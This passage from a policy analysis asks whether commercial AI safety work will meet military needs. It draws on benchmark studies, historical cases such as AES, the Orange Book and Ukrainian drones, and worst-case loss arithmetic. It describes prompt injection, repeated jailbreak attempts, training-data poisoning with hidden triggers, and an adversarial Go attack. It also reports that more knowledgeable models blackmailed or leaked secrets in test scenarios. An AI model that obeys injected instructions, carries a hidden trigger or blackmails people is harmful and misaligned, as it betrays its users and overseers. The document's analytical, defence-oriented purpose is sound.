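A small number of papers on a problem can mean that companies do little work on it or that they keep the work secret. Delaney and colleagues point out that secrecy is especially likely for robustness, because a paper on resisting attacks may help attackers. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep research secret. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may have been holding papers back from competitors. Paper counts therefore probably understate how well companies protect their own customers, but a ministry that runs its own models can't use defences that companies keep secret.

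Academic security research fills some of the gap, but much of it is about breaking systems. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) examined the works cited by 16 papers that systematise what is known about some part of AI security. He found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to one. He also examined 21 ordinary surveys. In the 15 for which he could calculate a ratio, attacks outnumbered defences by an average of 2.15 to one. Specialist security conferences and journals accounted for 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers, while general AI conferences and journals were close to even.

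Zhang blames the way researchers judge each other's work. An attack paper succeeds if the attack breaks one version of one system, perhaps in favourable conditions, but a defence has to withstand many attacks, including ones designed to get round it, without making the model slower or less useful. Attacks are also cheaper to study at a university. Researchers can show with ordinary laboratory equipment that a chip leaks information about the model running on it, but fixing the leak may require a new chip.

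The overall ratio of attack papers to defence papers depends heavily on which topics the reviewers chose. One of the 16 reviews, on attacks against systems whose inner workings the attacker cannot see, cites 172 attack papers and five defence papers. Another, on methods with mathematical guarantees, cites 162 defence papers and 19 attack papers. If a paper is counted once for each review that cites it, the overall ratio is 1.40 to one. It falls to 1.10 without the first review and rises to 1.92 without the second. Still, 11 of the 16 reviews cite more attack papers than defence papers.

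Zhang acknowledges that citations in reviews don't fully represent what researchers produce, and that his sample may leave out much work on alignment and governance. He also partly accepts two replies, that researchers may need to understand how systems fail before they can defend them, and that the shortage may be of engineers who can apply known defences. The second resembles the Singapore group's complaint that developers don't adopt existing methods. Zhang's count doesn't separate companies from universities, so it can't show that companies neglect defence. It does suggest that a company or ministry searching the public literature for ready-made protection will often find more ways a system can fail than ways to secure it.

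### Does safety improve as models do?

Companies might meet security needs without studying them if safety improved automatically as models became more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on dozens of models in *Safetywashing*. They worried that companies could "safetywash" by presenting ordinary progress as progress on safety.

They first gave each model a single score for general capability. They put its results on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into a table *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A statistical method called principal component analysis then found the weighting of the tests, *PC*₁, that best separated the models:

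capability score of model *i* = (*B* · *PC*₁)ᵢ

With only two equally weighted tests, a model one standard deviation above average on both would score about 1.4. For the 26 chat models, this single score accounted for 71% of the variation in all the results.

Next they ranked the same models on safety tests and compared the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means the more capable model is always the safer one, 0 means the rankings are unrelated, and −1 means the order is reversed. They treated correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other.

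| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | +0.79 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | +0.62 |
| Recognising everyday moral norms | ETHICS | +0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | +0.81 |
| Being confident only when right | RMS calibration error | +0.20 |
| Avoiding bias | Three tests | −0.37 to +0.33 |
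| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not repeating the user's opinions back | Sycophancy | −0.67 |

A high correlation may mean that a useful property develops without special effort, which would support the spillover argument, or that the test measures capability under another name. Ren and colleagues favour the second explanation for TruthfulQA, which they regard as largely a test of accuracy. They suggest that what models know may differ from what they tend to do. The more capable models were better at recognising moral norms but flattered their users more. Knowing right from wrong does little to prevent misuse unless the model acts on that knowledge, and if it doesn't, a more capable model gives a criminal more help.

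In *The bitter lesson for AI safety research*, a forum post about the same work, the researchers reported that around half of the safety tests correlated highly with capability. They advised safety researchers to focus on problems that larger models don't solve. Jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's refusals, seem to be one such problem. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), which reuses the researchers' data, lists three tests of jailbreak resistance among those on which a company can't improve its score simply by building a more capable model.

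These models are old now, but later studies also fail to find a single quality called safety that rises with capability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares how 56 tests rank models. Tests of the same capability tend to agree, but tests of refusal, bias or the ability to spot unsafe content often disagree, and their correlations are frequently zero or negative. The tests may still be good, since each of these terms may cover several different properties.

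*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to a replication, though only a partial one. It tested about 20 models released in 2024 and 2025. Models' general knowledge correlated with success at customer-service tasks (+0.60), but barely with refusing harmful requests under jailbreaks (+0.08). It correlated negatively with good behaviour in fictional scenarios (−0.44), where more knowledgeable models were more inclined to commit blackmail or leak secrets. When the researchers added newer models, for a total of about 40, the last two correlations moved to +0.34 and −0.16, but the samples are too small to establish a real change. The researchers, who work independently, call the study exploratory and ran each model only once per test. The results cast doubt on a dependable link between knowledge and safety, but they can't show whether a weaker link is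 positive or negative.

There are signs that more capable AI agents are less safe. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites preliminary results, which it did not verify, from four teams that built safety tests. One team reported that more capable models were more vulnerable to adversaries, and the other three reported that more capable models misbehaved more on their own. More capable agents may be more vulnerable because they are better at following instructions, including an attacker's.

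### Prompt injection, an attack that customers care about

AI companies have a commercial reason to work on at least one adversarial problem. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in what an AI agent reads, as in the earlier examples of the email assistant and the doctored invoice. The victim is usually the customer, who can stop paying for the agent. The Singapore list puts defences against prompt injection under the use of agents in the economy, where it describes doubts about reliability and security as a leading obstacle to adoption.

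This is the best evidence that companies have a reason to study adversaries. Attackers are deliberately trying to make the system fail, and the seller loses business if they succeed. A good commercial defence would also help the intelligence agency with its captured files.

Wang and colleagues compared 18 models across several tests, which gives some idea of how far developers had got. One of the tests, InjecAgent, had 300 cases in which the material an agent reads contains an instruction to do harm or steal data. Eight models resisted at least 87% of the instructions, including all six of OpenAI's, which scored from 87% to 94%. Three Llama models from Meta, whose weights anyone can download, resisted only about a third. The largest of them did no better than the smallest, so more capability alone had not solved the problem.

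The same models did less well on AgentHarm, a test in which the user is the adversary. It gives an agent harmful tasks and grades how much of each it completes. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini resisted 89% of the hidden instructions but met, on average, 69% of the criteria for completing the harmful tasks. A small Llama model showed the opposite pattern, resisting 32% of the hidden instructions and meeting only 11% of the criteria. The 11% may partly reflect incompetence, because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe.

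Across the wider group of 21 models, resistance to hidden instructions was only weakly correlated with refusal under jailbreaks. The correlation was +0.21 after adjusting for general knowledge, which could easily be chance in a sample that small. A company can therefore make real progress against the attack its customers fear without getting much better at stopping malicious customers. The results for OpenAI's models are what one would expect if commercial pressure did more for the first problem than for the second, but a comparison of so few models can't show that it was the cause.

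Even for prompt injection, it is hard to tell from a score of 90% how safe a system is. The test uses a fixed set of cases and doesn't include an attacker who changes tactics after a failed attempt. Wang and colleagues also excluded responses they could not score, which made up more than 60% of the total for one model. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts on a real system are unlikely to be independent, and a skilled attacker would start with the ones most likely to work. A shop where a person approves every payment could perhaps accept that risk, but an agency whose agent sorts captured files without supervision probably could not.

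## Has civilian technology met military needs in the past?

Commercial defences against prompt injection are too new to have a record in war, but armed forces have used other civilian technologies against real enemies. Scholars of the defence industry call it spin-on when an army adopts something that civilians developed for themselves, and spin-off when military technology passes to civilians. The internet is an example of spin-off, because it grew out of Arpanet, a research network the Pentagon paid for. The spillover argument is in effect a forecast of spin-on in AI safety.

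Spin-on is often commercial off-the-shelf procurement, in which a government buys a product that is already on sale instead of commissioning its own. This is usually cheaper and quicker, because other customers have helped to pay for the development. However, the product reflects its developers' threat model, meaning their idea of who the adversary is and what that adversary wants, knows and can do. For example, a manufacturer that designs a bicycle lock to withstand a thief with bolt cutters for two minutes may not have planned for a spy who can study the lock in a laboratory for a year.

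### Encryption

Armed forces and spies need codes that an enemy can't break, even after recording years of messages and capturing the machines that sent them. The US government long relied on secret methods designed by the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes. Businesses and civilian agencies used a public method, the 1977 Data Encryption Standard (DES).

An encryption method scrambles a message with a secret number, the key. Anyone who knows the method can try every possible key until the message makes sense. DES keys have 56 bits, so there are about 72 quadrillion (2⁵⁶) of them, and by the late 1990s that was too few to prevent such a search. *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Smid, 2021) recounts how thousands of computers working together found a key in 96 days in 1997. A year later, a purpose-built machine called Deep Crack found one in 56 hours.

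The market had been slow to respond. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government body in charge of DES, reviewed the standard about every five years, and organisations that had installed a lot of DES equipment tended to favour keeping it. The government's own alternative did worse. In 1993 it proposed a tamper-resistant chip that used a classified encryption method called SKIPJACK and had a system that let agents with a court order recover the key. Five outside experts examined SKIPJACK and saw no significant risk that it could be broken by a shortcut. But a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories found a flaw in the key-recovery system in 1994, and manufacturers expected that nobody abroad would buy the chip. By 2001 the government had almost completely abandoned the scheme. Smid, who led the later work at NIST, wonders whether a larger group of designers would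 have avoided the flaw.

In 1997 NIST tried the opposite approach by announcing an open competition for an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), in which entrants had to publish their methods in full. This suited a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs stated in 1883 and cryptographers have followed since, that a code should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The designers therefore assumed an adversary as well informed as any an army might face.

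*Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker et al., 2000) describes 15 candidates for the standard, from companies and universities in twelve countries. NIST had no money to pay outside researchers, so it offered prestige to the winner and a subject for papers to everyone else. Cryptographers tried to break the entries, and by March 1999 they had claimed attacks on five. They also compared safety margins, meaning how many more rounds of scrambling each cipher used than the best known attack could break. If the margin was small, a slightly better attack might break the full cipher. In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, designed by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen.

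The shortest AES key has 128 bits, so there are 2⁷² times as many keys to try as there were for DES. At Deep Crack's pace, the search would take

56 hours × 2⁷² ≈ 3 × 10¹⁹ years.

A machine a billion times faster would still need 30 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. This calculation covers only trying the keys one by one. The years of public attack were meant to test whether a faster method existed.

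NIST intended AES for sensitive but unclassified information, and military use came later. The *National Policy on the Use of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*, from the US government's Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS, 2003), allowed agencies to use AES to protect information classified up to Secret, and up to Top Secret with the two longer key lengths. NSA (2021) still listed AES with 256-bit keys among the commercial methods approved for Top Secret.

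Of these cases, AES most clearly supports the spillover argument. Civilian and military users faced the same threat, the method cost little to adapt, and civilian demand was enormous. A study for NIST estimated the economic benefit of AES at $250 billion between 1996 and 2017, extrapolating from a survey. According to Smid, the 74 respondents who gave usable figures accounted for about $845 million.

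But the government took an active part. NIST set the requirements, organised the contest and chose the winner. NSA did not enter a candidate, but under the 2003 policy it had to review and certify every product that used AES for classified information. This review was needed because even a sound encryption method gives little protection if a programmer leaves the key where an enemy can read it. This fits the weak form of the argument, since civilian research supplied a very good base and the government paid for dedicated work to make it safe for classified information.

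### High-assurance computing

Around 1970 the US Air Force's Military Airlift Command wanted to keep all its missions on shared computers. Most of its flights carried ordinary cargo and passengers, but a few were secret, and some of the computers' users had no security clearance. A Pentagon task force had already concluded that no existing technology could safely do what the command wanted. It didn't expect ordinary commercial software to do so either, because companies had not designed their operating systems with security in mind. Lipner (2015), who took part in the effort to meet requests like the command's, traces its history in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*.

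One difficulty was that an enemy might plant a program that looked useful but secretly copied files. Most computers rely on discretionary controls, which let each user decide who may read a file. These give little protection against a planted program, because it runs with the permissions of whoever started it. The military wanted mandatory controls as well, under which the computer would label every file and block any ordinary program from copying Top Secret material to where someone with a lower clearance could read it.

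In 1972 an expert panel recommended putting these controls in a small core of software that would check every attempt to access information, protect itself from tampering, and be simple enough to analyse completely. The Air Force's Roger Schell called his version a security kernel and set up Project Guardian to build one into Multics, an existing time-sharing system. Some senior Air Force executives believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving, which is close to the strong form of the spillover argument. Lipner largely blames this belief for the headquarters' failure to fully fund the project, which had ended by 1976.

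The Pentagon's research agency kept similar projects going, but in the late 1970s the Pentagon changed its strategy. Instead of commissioning secure computers, it would publish criteria, test commercial products against them and let companies compete. It published the criteria in 1983, and people called them the Orange Book. They sorted products into classes, of which these are the main ones:

- C2: users control access to their own files, and the computer keeps a record of who did what.
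- B1: the computer also labels files and applies mandatory controls.
- B2 and B3: the software has a more careful structure and stands up better to attack.
- A1: mathematicians have also checked the design with formal proofs.

Officials expected companies to start at C2, add mandatory controls to reach B1 and then move on to the higher classes, which the military needed most. They thought commercial customers would want mandatory controls too, but by 1990 it was clear that those customers did not. Of the 76 evaluations completed between 1984 and 1998, only 15 were at B2 or above, and some of those were repeat evaluations of the same product.

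Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest computer manufacturers, came closest to supplying what the military had asked for. Its engineers spent much of the 1980s on a security kernel for its VAX computers, which was meant to reach A1 and would have let separate operating systems share one machine while keeping their data separate. Digital cancelled the kernel in 1990 because too few customers wanted it. IBM had built a B2 version of Xenix, an operating system for personal computers, but gave it to a security consultancy instead of continuing to sell it.

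The US National Research Council offered a general explanation in its 1999 book *Trust in Cyberspace*. According to Washington Technology's *Trust in Cyberspace* (1999), an article about the book, the Council found that imperfect information discourages both buyers and producers from investing in trustworthy systems, which leads to a market failure. Buyers struggled to tell a secure computer from an insecure one, much as business customers now struggle to compare the risks of AI products.

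The military's design also had serious faults. The Naval Research Laboratory tried an email system that followed the leading model of mandatory security and found it almost unusable. People had to make exceptions to get any work done, and the exceptions weakened the security guarantee. MacKenzie and Pottinger, in *Computer Security and the U.S. Military* (1997), say that engineers also could not in practice eliminate covert channels. For example, a planted program that is forbidden to copy a file could make the computer run slowly for a 1 and quickly for a 0, and an accomplice could read the secret from the delays.

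The evaluations also became a poor measure of security. Evaluators demanded design documents that companies wrote only to satisfy them, and one evaluator defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) had already warned that the Orange Book was not a complete basis for security. In the late 1990s independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software, and products that had passed an evaluation proved no more resistant to attack than others. By then several countries were replacing the Orange Book with shared international criteria, which kept many of the same practices.

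The Orange Book's lower classes did better. In 1987 the government required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, and most major companies then had their standard operating systems evaluated. Features that C2 required are now common, though Lipner isn't sure companies would have left them out without the requirement. He thinks the Orange Book did more harm than good overall, and that the government was too small a customer to change how companies built their products.

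His account is awkward for both sides of the dispute about AI. The executives who left the problem to industry were wrong about multilevel security, but the government's own specialists spent years on a design that few people could use. The history is also relevant to Rosenblatt and Berg's proposal to require alignment research in defence contracts. A purchasing rule worked when it required something close to what companies already sold. To get a different product, the Pentagon would have had to buy many more units or pay for the development itself.

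### Radiation-hardened chips

Chips in satellites and missiles have to keep working in radiation. A single fast particle can turn a stored 0 into a 1, and long exposure builds up trapped electric charge that eventually stops a chip from working. A nuclear explosion can deliver a damaging burst of radiation.

In the early 1960s, military and space programmes bought most of the first integrated circuits, particularly for the Minuteman II missile and the Apollo spacecraft, so manufacturers had a strong incentive to build what those programmes needed. Civilian demand then grew until the Pentagon accounted for only about 1% of chip sales. Commercial chips became far faster and cheaper than anything the military could have commissioned, but they were designed for office computers and pocket devices rather than military equipment.

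By the time NASA's Perseverance rover and Ingenuity helicopter reached Mars together in February 2021, ordinary chips had become much faster than radiation-hardened ones. Perseverance has a RAD750, a hardened relative of the processor in Apple's first iMac of 1998. The defence company BAE Systems makes the RAD750 and also supplies military spacecraft. Ingenuity, the smaller machine, carried a much faster processor designed for mobile phones. The helicopter made 72 flights, although NASA had planned no more than five.

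The success of NASA's Ingenuity helicopter suggests that commercial parts can do more in space than their designers intended. Its engineers added components to handle faults around its phone processor, and NASA could accept the risk because the helicopter was an experiment. But a missile-warning satellite has to work for years, including during a nuclear war, and its owners can't tell from normal use whether it would work in one.

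Commercial progress has had mixed effects on chips' resistance to radiation. As manufacturers made transistors smaller, the insulating layers became thinner and trapped less charge, which incidentally made some chips more tolerant of long exposure. But smaller transistors also store each bit with less charge, so a weaker particle can flip it.

Hardening is expensive mainly because the market is so small. Engineers may use special materials, or build three copies of a circuit and use the majority output, and both methods make the chip slower or more costly. If a hardened design costs $50 million to develop, that adds $50,000 to the price of each chip when 1,000 are sold, but would add only 50 cents per phone if it were spread over 100 million phones.

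The US government has therefore had to support the few manufacturers that remain. In 2019 the Pentagon agreed to put up to $170 million into SkyWater, a chipmaker in Minnesota, partly to produce hardened chips with features of 90 nanometres. By then, leading commercial factories were producing what the industry calls 7-nanometre chips. Civilian demand paid for the research that gave the military the basic technology, but civilian customers did not demand hardening, the property that military users needed most.

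### Vaccines and drugs against biological weapons

In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Civilian medicine helped because antibiotics that companies had developed for ordinary infections also work against anthrax, and thousands of people who might have inhaled the spores took them as a precaution.

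The government also wanted protection that ordinary medicine didn't offer. The existing anthrax vaccine required six injections over 18 months. There was no approved drug for smallpox, which the World Health Organization had declared eradicated in 1980, though a hostile state might have kept the virus. Few private customers would pay for an anthrax vaccine or a smallpox drug, because hospitals had no smallpox patients and most people would never be exposed to anthrax.

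Congress tried to create a market for vaccines and drugs against such threats. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy them, including ones that regulators had not yet approved. In November 2004 the Department of Health and Human Services gave VaxGen, a small Californian company, the first large contract, worth $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen would get the money only when it delivered the vaccine.

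VaxGen never delivered the vaccine. It did not stay stable in storage, and in late 2006 the Food and Drug Administration stopped VaxGen from starting its next trial. The department cancelled the contract that December. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, concluded in 2007 that officials had awarded the contract before the vaccine was mature enough, and that VaxGen had taken unrealistic risks in accepting it.

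The government had promised to buy the finished product, but that promise did not fund the years of work needed to finish it. A large drug company might have covered that cost itself, but large companies had more profitable things to do. In the month of the cancellation, Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) to fund late-stage development, and allowed the government to pay companies as they reached milestones.

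Regulators approved the first drug for smallpox in 2018 and a safer smallpox vaccine in 2019, both developed with heavy government support. Because infecting volunteers with smallpox would be unethical, the evidence that the drug worked came from animal experiments. In 2022, health services gave the vaccine to people at risk during an outbreak of mpox, a related disease. This civilian use was a spin-off from a public programme against biological weapons, and the demand came too late to have paid for the vaccine.

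### Drones and satellite internet in Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Ukrainian units needed to see beyond the next hill and to stay in contact after Russian attacks on telephone lines and radio links. Civilian companies could supply equipment for both within days. Soldiers and volunteers bought small camera drones, many made by the Chinese company DJI, and used them to direct artillery and drop grenades.

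The designers of small civilian drones had not expected large-scale jamming. A small drone usually depends on a radio link to its operator and on satellite signals to find its position, and a nearby transmitter can drown out both. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, estimated that Ukraine lost about 90% of the drones it used between February and July 2022. An average quadcopter survived about three flights. In May 2023 RUSI estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, with Russian electronic warfare a major cause.

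DJI's drones have a safety feature that worked against its users. The drones broadcast their own position and their pilot's so the police can find someone flying near an airport. In 2022, Ukrainian officials complained that Russian troops could use DJI's receivers to locate drone pilots. The feature worked as intended, but its design depended on the people receiving the broadcasts having good intentions.

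The drones remained useful despite heavy losses because they were cheap and factories could replace them. By early 2025 both sides relied on small attack drones that workshops assembled largely from commercial parts. RUSI estimated in February 2025 that 60% to 80% of the Ukrainian ones failed to reach their targets, depending on the place and the pilot's skill. It also credited small drones with 60% to 70% of the damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. If one drone in five arrives and each costs about $500, a unit spends about $2,500 for each one that gets through, far less than the price of a modern anti-tank missile. These estimates draw heavily on wartime Ukrainian sources, and the failure rate doesn't separate jamming from gunfire, faults and pilots' mistakes.

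The civilian drones were a starting point, and engineers on both sides kept changing them. They moved the radio links to new frequencies whenever jammers caught up. From 2024 many drones trailed a thin optical fibre, kilometres long, which radio jamming can't affect. Much of this work was dedicated military research, even if it took place in small workshops.

Satellite internet also had a mixed record. About an hour before the invasion, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a commercial network owned by the American company Viasat, which Ukraine's armed forces also used. Starlink, owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, began to fill the gap within days. In March 2022, Musk said that jamming had blocked some terminals for hours at a time and that a software update had bypassed it. The following month, a Pentagon electronic warfare official said that Starlink had fixed the problem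 the day after reports of it appeared, and that the military could not have moved so fast.

SpaceX could react quickly because it ran the network, employed the programmers and could update every terminal at once. It also had thousands of satellites, built mainly for civilian customers, so there was no single target to jam. However, outsiders know about the speed of the repair mostly from Musk and the Pentagon official. The advantage also did not last everywhere. In May 2024 The New York Times reported that Russian forces had interrupted Starlink along part of the northern front.

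Ukraine's army also came to depend on one company's decisions. In September 2022 Musk declined a Ukrainian request to provide coverage near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Starlink service in Ukraine began as an emergency donation, but by June 2023 the Pentagon had contracted SpaceX to supply it.

### What the cases have in common

Civilian technology gave the military something useful in every case. Whether it was enough depended on how closely the civilian and military threats matched, how many civilians wanted the same protection, and how much the technology cost to adapt.

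| Case | Shared threat model | Civilian market | Cost of adaptation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Yes: an attacker who knows the method | Very large | Low: longer keys and checks on each product | Civilian standard protects Top Secret information |
| High-assurance computing | Partly: few businesses feared planted programs enough to accept strict controls | Large for computers, tiny for the strictest controls | High: a new design and formal proofs | Basic controls spread, but most of the strongest systems disappeared |
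| Radiation-hardened chips | No: most chips never meet much radiation | Very large for chips, tiny for hardened ones | High: special production in small numbers | Hardened chips lag behind and need public money |
| Defence against biological weapons | Partly: some common antibiotics work against anthrax | Almost none for smallpox or new anthrax vaccines | High: years of development and trials | First big contract failed, and later public funding worked better |
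| Drones in Ukraine | No: few hobbyists face jamming | Large | Low for each drone, but changes never stop | Useful at once, with heavy losses |
| Starlink in Ukraine | Partly | Large | Low for software updates | Quick recovery from early jamming, but dependence on one company |

The six cases were not randomly sampled, so they can't be used to estimate how often civilian technology succeeds in military use. They are well known partly because they went unusually well or badly. Choosing lorries, weather forecasting or office software instead would probably have made civilian technology look better, since armies use all of these with little alteration. Statistical studies of defence research cover many more projects, though in less detail. The cases also can't separate the effects of different causes. Encryption, for example, had both a shared threat and a huge market, so it doesn't show what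 would have happened with only one of them.

Encryption resembles the part of AI safety that deals with attacks both customers and governments fear, such as commands hidden in documents. Both technologies can be copied for almost nothing, and open testing can expose weak methods. But cryptographers can define success exactly: an attacker without the key should learn nothing useful from the scrambled message. Nobody can define a harmful request so precisely, because the same question about a virus may come from a doctor or a terrorist. Encryption also works without any judgment of its users' intent.

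The economics of the Orange Book are closer to those of AI safety. In both cases, buyers struggle to judge what they are getting, governments are a small part of the market, and a company can learn to pass a test without making its product much safer. One hopeful difference is that businesses in the 1980s had little use for mandatory controls, while many business customers today want AI agents that ignore a stranger's instructions.

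Radiation-hardened chips are a fair comparison for military needs that have almost no civilian counterpart, such as recognising false radar echoes. But the comparison overstates the cost, because software needs no special factory and, once it works, can be copied for almost nothing. It also understates the threat, because an adversary can look for weak spots in a system. Radiation doesn't adapt in this way, so a chip that passes its tests today should pass the same ones next year.

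Preventing the misuse of AI to make weapons has the same problems as biodefence. The harm would be rare and enormous, it would fall mostly on people who are not customers, and nobody can run a realistic test. But an AI company decides who may use the models on its own computers, while a drug company has no control over who releases anthrax. Governments can therefore make AI companies responsible for some of the harm, through regulation or liability, and can also offer to pay for protection.

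The war in Ukraine is the closest precedent for an adaptive adversary, one that studies a defence and changes its method in response. A model that a company runs on its own computers resembles Starlink, while a copy on an isolated military computer is more like a drone in a soldier's backpack, which needs someone nearby who can alter it. Drone pilots usually know at once when they have lost a drone, but an analyst whose AI system has accepted false data may see only a plausible, confidently worded report.

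## Why can a method that works for ordinary users fail against an adversary?

A safeguard can have an excellent record with ordinary users and still be easy to defeat, because ordinary users rarely send the inputs that make it fail. An adversary searches for those inputs and sends little else. Researchers call this the difference between average-case and worst-case performance.

### Average-case and worst-case performance

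Let *x* be an input to an AI system, such as a request or a file. Let *p*(*x*) be the share of ordinary inputs that are *x*, and let *ℓ*(*x*) be the loss, meaning the harm that results when the system handles *x*. Average-case performance is the expected loss over ordinary inputs:

average-case loss = Σ *p*(*x*) · *ℓ*(*x*)

Worst-case performance is the largest loss over *A*, the set of inputs that an adversary can choose:

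worst-case loss = max *ℓ*(*x*), for *x* in *A*

A system's average loss depends on how often ordinary people send each input, but its worst-case loss does not. Suppose a bank's assistant makes everyday mistakes that cost an average of 2 cents per request. It also has a fault that makes it pay out $10 million in response to one strange request, which ordinary customers send once in a trillion requests. The fault adds only a thousandth of a cent to the average loss. Halving the everyday mistakes would save the bank a cent per request, but the worst-case loss would still be $10 million. A company that judges its engineers by the average loss has almost no reason to fix the fault.

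A low average also guarantees very little about any particular input. If no loss is negative, no single term in the sum can be larger than the total, so

*ℓ*(*x*) ≤ average-case loss / *p*(*x*)

If the average loss is 2 cents per request, an input that makes up one request in a trillion could still cost up to $20 billion.

Better average performance sometimes helps against adversaries too, because a change that fixes everyday mistakes may also fix a rare fault. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the non-profit research institute FAR.AI, acknowledges that general training on large amounts of data makes image-recognition systems harder to fool. But by its figures, protection against attacks still lagged far behind ordinary accuracy after nearly a decade of research, which DARPA helped to fund. The best system correctly identified 91.0% of pictures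 in ImageNet, a standard test. DensePure, a leading defended system, could guarantee a correct answer for 77.8% of the pictures if an attacker altered them very slightly. If the changes were three times as large, but still invisible to people, the guarantee covered only 54.6%. An ordinary system had identified 62% correctly in 2012, when no one was attacking it.

The protection also made DensePure less accurate on unaltered pictures. It identified 84% of them correctly, a level that undefended systems had reached four years earlier. FAR.AI's essay calls this loss of accuracy a "robustness tax", by analogy with the alignment tax. The loss matters for the spillover argument because every customer would get a less accurate system, while only those who were attacked would benefit from the protection.

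### Repeated attempts

An adversary who can't find a fault by skill may find one by persistence. Suppose a safeguard fails once in 10,000 tries, and each try is independent of the others. An ordinary user who makes one risky request a week would wait almost 200 years, on average, to see it fail. The chance that it fails at least once in 20,000 tries is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000 ≈ 86%

A program can make 20,000 tries automatically, so refusing 99.99% of harmful requests may not be enough. The company can also watch for suspicious requests and close the account. If each unsuccessful try has a 1% chance of getting the account closed, an adversary can expect to make only about 100 tries before losing it. The chance of succeeding first is

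0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 1%

An adversary with 100 accounts does much better. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0099)^100 ≈ 63%

Detection can therefore be as useful as refusal. If the company raises the chance that a failed try gets an account closed from 1% to 10%, each account has about a 0.1% chance of success, and 100 accounts together have about a 10% chance. Making the safeguard ten times harder to beat, so that it fails once in 100,000 tries, would have the same effect. If the closure rate stays at 1% but the company can tell that one person controls all 100 accounts, and closes them all when it first catches one, the adversary's chance falls back to about 1%.

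How a company responds after a safeguard fails also matters. A bank may be able to stop a fraudulent payment the next morning, but nobody can take back instructions for making a weapon once an adversary has read them. The company has to rely more on refusal when the harm is quick and permanent. If it closes accounts more readily, it will also cut off some honest customers by mistake.

These calculations assume that every try has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. Real attempts may be less dangerous than that, since 20,000 versions of the same clumsy request may all fail for the same reason. But a real adversary learns from failed tries, so later ones can be more likely to succeed. Suppose the chance of success is 1 in 10,000 on the first try, 2 in 10,000 on the second, and keeps rising at that rate. The adversary then reaches an 86% chance of success after about 200 tries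 instead of 20,000. At a 1% risk of closure per failure, they would lose about two accounts along the way. Only tests of deployed safeguards can supply real figures, but a safeguard's failure rate against people who aren't learning from their failures is a poor guide to how long it will last against an adversary.

Once one adversary finds a wording that works, others can copy it until the company fixes the flaw, so their attempts are not independent either.

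### What else an adversary can choose

A defender usually has to choose a method first, and an adaptive adversary then designs an attack to fit it. Published defences have often failed when researchers retested them with attacks adapted to them, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) and *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) both report.

An adversary can also pick the weakest part of a system. Suppose a filter misses 0.01% of harmful requests in typed English and 5% of those in photographs of handwriting. If 1% of harmful requests arrive as photographs, the filter misses about 0.06% on average, which looks excellent. But an adversary who discovers the difference will send only photographs, and one in 20 will get through. More work on typed English would improve the average without slowing this adversary.

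Sometimes no single request is harmful. A fraudster who wants to rob pensioners might ask an assistant for a polite letter in the style of a bank, then for a list of social clubs for retired people, and later for help forwarding calls. Each request has an innocent use, and a safeguard that judges them separately will allow all three. To measure worst-case loss here, a company would have to consider sequences of requests as well as single ones. If the fraudster uses a different company's assistant for each step, no company can examine the whole sequence.

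The attack can also begin before anyone uses the system. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) describes training in which several participants contribute worked answers and a model learns from the highest-scoring ones. The scores depend mainly on each answer's format and correctness, so a malicious participant can attach harmful text to a correct solution and the model learns both. If the harmful behaviour appears only after a trigger that ordinary users never send, tests based on ordinary use won't reveal it.

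### A superhuman Go program and its weak spot

The board game Go is a well-controlled test of whether great skill protects an AI system from adversaries. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. The researchers expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, because Go programs are built to beat opponents, and an opponent can only place a stone or pass.

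The researchers kept a copy of KataGo fixed and trained a second program, the adversary, by playing it against that copy. The adversary had access to the KataGo network's output for any position, but not to its weights. Training the first adversary took only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

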